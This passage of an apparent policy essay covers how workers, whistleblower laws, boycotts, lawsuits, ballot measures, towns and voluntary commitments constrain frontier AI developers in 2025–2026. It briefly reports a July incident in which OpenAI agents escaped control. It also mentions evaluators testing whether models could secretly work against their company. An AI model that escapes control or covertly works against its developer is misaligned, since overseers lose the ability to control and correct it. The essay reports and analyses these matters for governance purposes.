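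The unions would represent about 1,000 people, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count. As of early December, staff were still waiting for the ballot. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that another union, Prospect, has an agreement that lets it speak to Google's UK employees. The agreement may help Prospect recruit members but does not let it bargain for them.

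The DeepMind campaigners want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore the weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Union recognition may not get them any of this. The unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside the scope of bargaining. Google could agree to discuss those subjects but would not have to.

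The right to refuse work is the most promising demand because it resembles an ordinary term of employment. Its effect would depend on how many people used it. If 40 of the 50 people who could do a project refused, Google might have to abandon it, but if only five refused, their colleagues could take over.

Some staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models. British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about employment matters, so a strike over a Pentagon contract would be legally riskier than one over pay. A recognised union could instead offer to accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for an ethics clause, which would show how much its members would give up for their principles.

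### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers do not need to be numerous or hard to replace if they can give evidence to someone with power over the company. SB 53 protects some of them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but it was still pending in Congress in November 2026 despite its sponsor's attempt to fast-track it in September, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

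| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
| What they may report | A serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger |
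| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

Other employees in California have protection too, but only if they report a breach of the law. This could include a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

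The California Legislature made retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive it.

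The definition of catastrophic risk leaves large gaps. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Suppose a security engineer discovers that criminals could use a model to attack hundreds of hospitals. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that attacks directed by humans do not count, so the law would protect the engineer's warning only if the company had also broken a rule.

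Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute that shows why the burden of proof matters. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because the harm she warned about does not fit its definition of catastrophic risk.

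SB 53 does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangers. An earlier draft covered contractors, but legislators removed them to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law also does not protect someone who warns the public directly, as Coxon did on social media. The state can fine a company no more than $10,000 for retaliation, so the threat of an employee lawsuit is a stronger deterrent.

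A protected report may also prompt no action. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a dangerous activity is legal. A draft House bill from June 2026 would add federal whistleblower protections but override state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

### Data workers

AI companies also depend on people, usually hired through outside contractors, who label training data and rate models' answers. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for a safety filter. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some said the work had left them mentally scarred. When Sama ended the contract early, some lost their jobs and most of the others moved to lower-paid work.

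These workers can see harms that few others see, but companies can replace them much more easily than they can replace researchers. The workers rarely own shares in the developer, and the developer can say it is not their employer. In 2025, for example, Wired reported that a contractor had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that the contractor was responsible for their employment.

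Data workers in Nairobi have helped form a union. But a union that wins higher pay from one contractor may lose the work to a cheaper contractor elsewhere. If AI developers themselves signed an agreement like the Bangladesh Accord, it could cover all their contractors and provide for independent inspections and arbitration. Researchers at headquarters have the bargaining power to demand such an agreement, although it is not among the main demands at DeepMind.

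### Whose interests workers serve

Employees who own shares profit when their company succeeds. An engineer with $4 million in shares loses $400,000 if a delayed release cuts the share price by 10%, and receives nothing for any harm the delay prevents. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere. The 2023 OpenAI letter is much weaker evidence of its signatories' motives, because bringing Altman back also protected their share sale.

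Staff have generally won more improvements to their own employment terms than changes to how companies use their models. Companies concede most readily when they have little to lose, so this pattern doesn't prove that staff care more about themselves. But it means the public can't rely on workers' bargaining power for protection.

Even selfless workers don't necessarily represent the public. Many voters want their country's military to have the best available AI, and many others share the DeepMind campaigners' objections. Nobody outside the company chose its researchers to settle that disagreement. The researchers have a stronger claim to be heard on technical matters, such as whether a test was adequate or a safeguard works.

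Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest how a company could use that knowledge. They cite Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished. Before an important AI decision, they want someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome to record any objections. An outside supervisor would keep the objector's name private, but the public would learn who had overruled the objection.

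A factory that stops for a false alarm can usually restart within minutes, but a false alarm that delayed a frontier model by a month might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer would therefore more readily accept a duty to answer every objection in writing than a rule that let any employee stop a release.

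## Users, affected communities and the public

Researchers at an AI company can find one another easily and stop work together, but its users are scattered around the world and most have little at stake individually. Suppose a chatbot's new privacy terms cost each of 50 million users $4 a year. Together they lose $200 million a year, but no user would spend an afternoon fighting over $4. People who live beside a data centre, or whose books a company copied, may lose far more without ever having dealt with the company.

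Users, affected communities and the public can put pressure on a developer if protesting takes almost no effort from each person, or if someone can act for the whole group. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, a court can let a few plaintiffs settle on behalf of thousands of others, campaigners can threaten to put a law to the voters, and a town can refuse a permit.

### Cancelling ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to give up ChatGPT, began in late January 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* describes its organisers as dozens of left-leaning Americans in their teens and twenties. They objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to a fund supporting President Trump. According to Financial News (2026), the organisers promised to continue until OpenAI's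 leaders pledged to stop funding Trump, the Republican Party and the technology industry's political groups.

The protest grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks with it had broken down over surveillance and autonomous weapons. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports from app data that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. But few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so a large percentage increase can involve a small share of users. ChatGPT's daily users in the US were down only 2% from a week earlier.

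QuitGPT said that more than 2.5 million people had joined the boycott of ChatGPT. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this total included people who had only pledged to stop or had shared news of the boycott. If 2.5 million people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. Airefs puts OpenAI's revenue that spring at about $25 billion a year, so the loss would have been 2.4%, and the actual loss must have been smaller. Revenue stayed near that level until May and had risen to a yearly rate of $40 billion by August.

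The boycott may still have had a lasting effect on some customers. YipitData followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude in December 2025. By the end of June, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. But the receipts don't show why people switched. Some may simply have preferred Claude, and Fortune (2026) had reported in early February, before the Pentagon deal, that ChatGPT was already losing ground to competitors.

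The protesters did see the contract change. Within days, Altman asked the Pentagon to rework an agreement that he admitted had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). The new wording bars the Pentagon from deliberately using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also covers personal data that the government buys from brokers, whereas the first version mentioned only private information. As of 3 March, the two sides had agreed on this text but not signed it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

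Customers did not win the concession alone, because OpenAI's staff and civil liberties campaigners were also objecting. The concession was also easy to make, since the Pentagon maintained that it had never intended to spy on Americans. QuitGPT had asked for an end to political donations, which the contract did not address. Nobody negotiated for the customers who left, so Altman could choose which of their complaints to answer. The new wording protects only Americans, although most ChatGPT users live in other countries.

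### The authors' settlement

Authors had a much stronger position because copyright law gave them a claim that a court could enforce. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites (The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors*). Two months later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

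The size of the payment makes sense given what Anthropic risked at trial. Copyright owners can claim damages for each work without proving how much money they lost. The settlement covers 482,460 books. At the ordinary minimum of $750 each, Anthropic would have owed $362 million, but at the maximum of $150,000 each it would have owed $72 billion, far more than it had. A 2% chance of owing the maximum amounts to an expected loss of about $1.4 billion.

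This was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same legal complaint. Fiss warned that a loose group often has nobody with the authority to accept a deal. In a class action, a judge solves this problem by appointing representatives and lawyers for the class. The lawyers must try to notify every member. Members can then object to the settlement, or opt out and keep their right to sue. The settlement takes effect only if the judge finds it fair.

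The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) suggests that most members were content. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the books, and only 350 had validly opted out by the deadline. The court also protected members from their own representatives by cutting the lawyers' fee from the requested $187.5 million to about $102 million. Earlier, Alsup had worried that the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers might pressure writers "behind the scenes" to accept a settlement they did not fully understand.

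Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites an estimate of $3,127 per book after costs. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the author and the publisher usually get half each. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 eligible titles, could therefore receive about $21 million, while a novelist with one book would get about $1,560. Many authors resented the split because they felt the copying had mainly harmed them. According to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026), nobody was due to be paid before the end of 2026. Several people have since filed appeals that could delay payment further.

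The settlement left out most of the pirated works. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025) notes that the databases contained about seven million works, but the class included only books with a standard commercial identifier and a timely US copyright registration. That rule excluded many foreign books. Eight Italian publishers asked for changes, but the court held that owners of works not covered by the settlement had no standing to object. Those owners can still sue, but they would have to bring their own case.

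The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel heard about the case from a friend one day after the deadline for opting out. She told the court that she could not read the notice because nobody had provided a Spanish translation. She then had a stroke. The court let her opt out late, and she has joined about 100 authors and publishers in suing Anthropic separately.

The agreement also includes few terms on future conduct. Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies, but it does not have to license books, name its sources or delete a model. It has said that it did not train any of its commercial models on the pirated collections. Authors can still sue over the models' outputs and over anything the company has done since 25 August 2025.

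Few other groups could copy this success. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a class action needs an existing legal wrong, and that courts may require each person to prove a separate loss. Partly for that reason, the UK Supreme Court stopped a privacy claim against Google on behalf of millions of iPhone users. People whose trust in the news has declined because of AI lack the fixed damages and list of titles that the authors who sued had.

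### A ballot measure on chatbots and children

California lets citizens put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. The campaign that threatened OpenAI with such a vote began in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, a charity that campaigns on children and technology. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other companies had opposed it (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*).

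Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with new restrictions on the AI systems that children could use. OpenAI responded with its own measure, which largely repeated existing law. Each measure provided that whichever got more votes would prevail, according to CalMatters (2026). Both sides therefore faced an expensive contest that they might lose, OpenAI to the stricter measure and the charity to a company with far more money for advertising.

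On 9 January 2026 they merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the joint measure would require companies to use technology to identify children, stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependency or simulating romance with them, and ban advertising aimed at them. According to MEXC, the charity gave up a ban on phones in schools and a right for families to sue AI companies over harm. The right to sue was the larger concession, because it would have let families enforce the rules themselves.

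Other child-safety campaigners had not agreed to this trade. One told LAist that OpenAI might welcome the measure because, once voters approved it, the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to change it. Weak rules could then outlast several generations of chatbots. The coalition set up to promote the joint proposal was less independent than its name implied. As of April, OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million, according to *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

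The legislature finally passed new rules, and on 10 September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the law. The law requires companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots and sometimes notify parents if a child threatens self-harm (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). It also limits the time young people can spend on AI platforms and restricts targeted advertising (CalMatters, *Newsom Signed 13 New Laws to Protect Kids from Technology*, 2026).

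OpenAI had gone from opposing a bill to endorsing a law within a year. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, thinks the law could become a national standard. The ballot threat is one plausible reason for the change, because it showed OpenAI that a veto would not end the matter. But Adam's death, his parents' lawsuit and growing public anger at social media companies also made opposition damaging to the company. Newsom signed a dozen other child-protection laws in the same week, and most of them had no ballot measure behind them.

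About half of US states and most countries have no comparable procedure. Even in California, only a group that can pay for signatures and advertising can make the threat believable.

### Towns that host data centres

Developers need land, power and water for their computers, and a local government can often refuse permission. In 2021 Google wanted to build two more data centres in The Dalles, a town of about 16,000 people in Oregon. The city council approved an agreement on water with these main terms:

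- Google pays about $28.5 million to expand the city's water system.
- The city owns the new equipment.
- Google transfers its rights to groundwater at the site to the city.
- The city supplies the new data centres with water.

Google also paid less property tax under a separate deal. The town got a larger water system that it could not easily have afforded, but residents had to judge the agreement without knowing how much water Google already used. When The Oregonian newspaper asked for the figure, the city went to court to keep it secret, arguing that it was Google's trade secret. The city released the records more than a year after approving the agreement. They showed that Google had used over a quarter of the town's water in 2021.

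The council had the authority to sign for residents, who could vote it out. But a council that wants investment may protect a company's secrets more carefully than its residents' interests. It also loses most of its bargaining power once the building is finished, much as the attorneys general did after OpenAI's restructuring. Because its concerns are local, a town can ask for quieter fans or a new reservoir but has little reason to ask how Google tests its models. If it did ask, Google could build somewhere else.

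Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, achieved more by challenging a permit already granted. Google's original design for a data centre there would have drawn up to 169 litres of groundwater a second during a long drought. A local group campaigned against it, and Google agreed to a cooling system that needed far less water. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the authorities had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then said it would restart the application. The residents owned no share of Google and took no part in its talks with the government, but they could go to a court independent of both.

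### Being heard without deciding

AI companies often prefer to ask the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. It trained an experimental model on the resulting list, which overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries in 2025 and changed some of its rules in response, but rejected other suggestions.

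These exercises can reveal problems that engineers have missed. But participants have no bargaining power, because the company loses nothing by ignoring them. Cohen and Suzor note that companies also choose the questions and tend to consult quickly about narrow matters, after making the main decisions. A panel might discuss how a chatbot should talk about abortion, but not whether to release a more powerful model. A vote can also hide a serious harm to a minority, since most participants may never have experienced it.

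Citizens' assemblies give people more time to consider an issue. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the wider population, and the members hear from experts before making recommendations. Meta has used a similar method to ask more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots. The participants spoke only for themselves, and Meta decided what to do with their advice.

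An assembly can have more effect when a government runs it. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited a random sample of citizens to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. About 450 took part. Within months the legislature passed a law that could make platforms pay victims if the platforms failed to check who was advertising. The citizens could only recommend this rule and relied on the legislature to impose it on companies that had not agreed.

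Microsoft AI, the part of Microsoft that develops its own models, published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 and accepted comments for six weeks. Unlike a panel, an open consultation lets people raise problems that the organisers did not think to ask about. But a six-week deadline is harder for a volunteer group in Kenya to meet than for a trade association with paid staff. More importantly, Microsoft can publish its final text without responding to the comments, whereas a US agency must respond to significant comments on a draft regulation, and a court can strike the regulation down if it does not. Civil society groups that commented on the EU's code had little more power, since independent experts decided what to accept, but that code was at least tied to a binding law.

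### Contestability

Cohen and Suzor argue that companies and governments should worry less about reaching consensus and more about contestability, meaning that people outside the company can challenge its decisions and the company has to respond. The right to challenge decisions has to last, because a chatbot may acquire new uses, and harm new groups, long after the company has finished consulting. One group's successful protest is not enough if the next group has to start from nothing.

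They set out three conditions. People must be able to organise, so that they can share costs and expertise. Power must be divided, so that someone other than the company's leaders can check a decision. People also need information from sources other than the company. The table applies these conditions to the cases above.

| Case | Ability to organise | An independent check | Independent information |
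|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cancellations | Easy online, but with no formal role | None on behalf of users | Press reports and app data |
| Authors' settlement | Representatives appointed by a court | A judge | Internal evidence obtained through the lawsuit |
| Adam's Law | An established charity and bereaved parents | The legislature | Some, including evidence from a lawsuit |
| The Dalles | An elected council | The council, which also wanted the investment | Very little until a newspaper fought for it |
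| Cerrillos | A residents' group | An environmental court | Documents from the permit process |
| Company consultations | Little, since most participants take part as individuals | None | Mostly what the company provides |

The authors and the residents of Cerrillos, Chile, come closest to meeting all three conditions, and both relied on courts. Even they could challenge only certain decisions. The residents could challenge the water supply but not what Google did with the computers, and the authors would need a new lawsuit to challenge Anthropic's next collection of data.

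Several rights used together may work better than one. Cohen and Suzor give the example of "robodebt", an Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare based on automated calculations. Complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman and parliamentary inquiries all helped to expose it, and each drew on information or powers that the others lacked.

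The article also proposes letting public interest groups enforce promises in government contracts for AI. Under this rule, a civil liberties group could have asked a court to enforce the surveillance clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract. At present only OpenAI and the Pentagon can do that, and both might prefer to overlook a breach. A drawback is that groups could bring weak cases to delay a competitor or gain publicity. Cohen and Suzor suggest objective criteria for deciding who may bring a claim.

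### Who speaks for the public

In all these cases the people who bargained were better organised than the people they affected. QuitGPT's founders were young and left-leaning, whereas ChatGPT's users hold every political view. Parents did not elect Common Sense Media, and it gave up a right to sue that some of them wanted. Publishers had lawyers and long lists of titles, while many authors learned about the settlement from friends. Cohen and Suzor cite research showing that technology companies give more attention to groups that represent major sources of revenue. The danger is that a company will make a deal with the most convenient group and then describe the deal as the public's choice.

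Defenders of bargaining can reply that legislatures have the same fault. Industry lobbyists obtained a veto of the 2025 chatbot bill, which parents' groups had supported, and legislators hear more from organised interests than from anyone else. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares real negotiations with an ideal parliament. The two are still not equal, because adult citizens can vote against a legislator but not against the head of a charity.

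More formal representation would be hard to design. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose consulting affected groups about low-risk AI, having them deliberate in panels about medium-risk AI and giving them a veto over high-risk AI. They concede that they have no clear way to identify who legitimately represents a community. A veto makes that problem more serious, because whoever holds it could block a medical system that other patients want.

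Poor representation does less damage when people who disagree with a deal can leave it. An author who disliked the settlement could opt out and sue, as Esquivel did, but the ballot measure, if passed, would have bound the next legislature and any parents who disliked it. Agreements that bind everyone therefore need something beyond one group's signature, such as a vote of the legislature or a court's approval.

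People outside the United States and the EU have the fewest ways to object, since most of the leading developers are based abroad and a small country's market may not be worth a concession. Their governments can sometimes give them bargaining power. A 2021 Australian law allows the government to make a large platform negotiate with news publishers. If the talks fail, an arbitrator chooses between the two sides' final offers. The law worked as a penalty default, because Google and Meta quickly signed deals with publishers to avoid coming under it.

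Cohen and Suzor call this a flawed precedent because it helped one group of companies bargain with another. They are more hopeful about data cooperatives, which would negotiate with AI developers on behalf of the people whose data the developers want. But either kind of group would face the same threat that the other side will withdraw. Meta declined to renew its Australian deals in 2024, and it has blocked news in Canada since 2023 to avoid paying under a similar law.

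## Voluntary safety commitments without sanctions

Since 2023, frontier developers have repeatedly promised governments and the public that they will build AI safely. In most cases, nobody can punish them for breaking these promises. Their record shows how much they will do without penalties, and so how much a negotiated agreement would have to add.

### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers, protect model weights against theft, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and report what their models could and could not do. The promises were to last until laws on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no procedure for checking whether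 companies kept their promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each of the 16 companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

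The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

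Some of these scores are probably too low, because a company may guard its weights well but publish little about it. The details would help a thief, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Other scores are generous, since several companies received full marks for labelling images and sound although they made no models that produce either. The study also could not show what the companies would have done without the commitments, and the OECD's review of environmental agreements had the same problem. The study's clearest result is that nearly half of what the companies promised still could not be confirmed from public information more than a year after most of them signed.

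At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each would decide what level of risk was intolerable, publish a framework for staying below it, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Twelve developers published a framework, which outsiders can easily verify. It is much harder to know whether a company would give up a profitable model, especially when it sets its own limit and can change it.

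### Safety policies that companies can rewrite

Changing a safety policy is not always a bad sign. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these policies to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He thought the research could take decades to mature. On this view, a lack of rigour matters less than whether companies keep revising their policies and resolve the questions they have left open. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he is not a neutral judge, but his argument is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast.

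If companies revise their safety policies only because they have learned from experience, the revisions should mostly make the policies better. Zhu's 2026 study is evidence against this, because it found that three quarters of changes to safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. Some of the weakened commitments may have been mistakes that companies were right to correct. But a company that had learned only from experience would presumably have found that some rules were too lax as well.

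In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The revised version lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The company was candid about competitive pressure, but the clause means that one careless company could lead a more careful one to lower its standards.

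Even a numerical promise can be hard to check. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety, but Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left in 2024, claimed that it had not kept the pledge. Altman then reaffirmed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders could not determine whether OpenAI had kept the pledge without seeing how it allocated its computing resources.

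Reputation gives companies some reason to keep their promises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that competitors almost always became more interested in those practices afterwards. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. Pressure from recruiting works only for practices that recruits know and care about.

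### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine reports that the chief executives signed for every company except OpenAI, which sent its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, did not sign.

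The accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency in charge of compliance, as the National Law Review points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". Still, it marked a change of policy. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best qualified to evaluate models because of those groups' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

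The accord describes four layers of control but originally set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the deadlines in the table. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines in full.

| Layer | What companies agreed in December | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
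| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size and authority |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what they may see, how they test, when they must finish and whether they publish |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What it must do about a serious problem |

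A company could meet every deadline without learning much about its safety. Suppose it hires an auditor on 31 December, gives the auditor a few selected documents in February and receives a report in August. The board committee could meet in January as planned but would have no audit to discuss. The auditor would also be judging the company by standards the company wrote itself.

The companies agreed to hire an auditor but will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

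The accord doesn't increase the expected penalty for a breach, but the government can hurt a company in other ways, such as with the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify the results and pursue enforcement. He mentioned existing product liability law as part of that system. The December deadlines at least give the task force something definite to ask about in January.

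### Promises of access for outside evaluators

Two of the signatories had already made a stronger promise that overlaps with the accord's third layer. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

In October, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to its models to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

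| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems broadly similar to those of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models and records for an agreed topic, but not the company's internal messages |
| Whom they can question | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | Apollo can speak to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
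| What they can publish | Their own assessments without approval, apart from narrow categories such as customer data | Findings after OpenAI removes confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, but six people cannot examine everything a frontier developer does. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners. METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit with a narrower role, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

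OpenAI's programme is useful but does not match what Altman promised. Apollo has four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company, and Transluce has six weeks to review some of its safety tests. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns only from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though checking this was a main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

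OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. But it had dismissed three safety employees in October. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whichever account is right, the remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

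OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four contracts may well satisfy the accord, which calls only for an independent evaluator. A weak promise to the government in late September thus gave OpenAI an easier standard than the one Altman had set two weeks earlier.

### Why competitors struggle to slow down together

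Amodei's September plan began with outside evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Altman and Musk supported the plan within hours, but not everyone meant the same thing by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents inside a company, such as the escape of OpenAI agents in July, when about 95% of the agents that escaped were running on an unreleased model.

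Each company also fears falling behind if it slows down alone, but an agreement to slow down together may be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their benefits. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

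Suppose three developers agree not to train any model above a certain size before 2028. A court could see this as a limit on output and refuse to consider the argument that it made the world safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering endangered the public. The developers would face much less legal risk if they instead paid for joint research into safety tests and each decided for itself when to train, but this would do less to stop a race, because any of them could go ahead whenever it liked.

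Existing antitrust exemptions, such as one for joint research, give only partial protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competitors discuss limits on the pace of development. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to Huamani and Chan. Both can be right, because a company can test its own models more carefully without permission but may need permission to agree on a limit with a competitor. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, because developers could obey it without a private agreement.

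Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training a model before using it in research on future ones. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly shows how far a company that favours a slowdown will go before its competitors are required to do the same.

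### The dispute over how to measure capability

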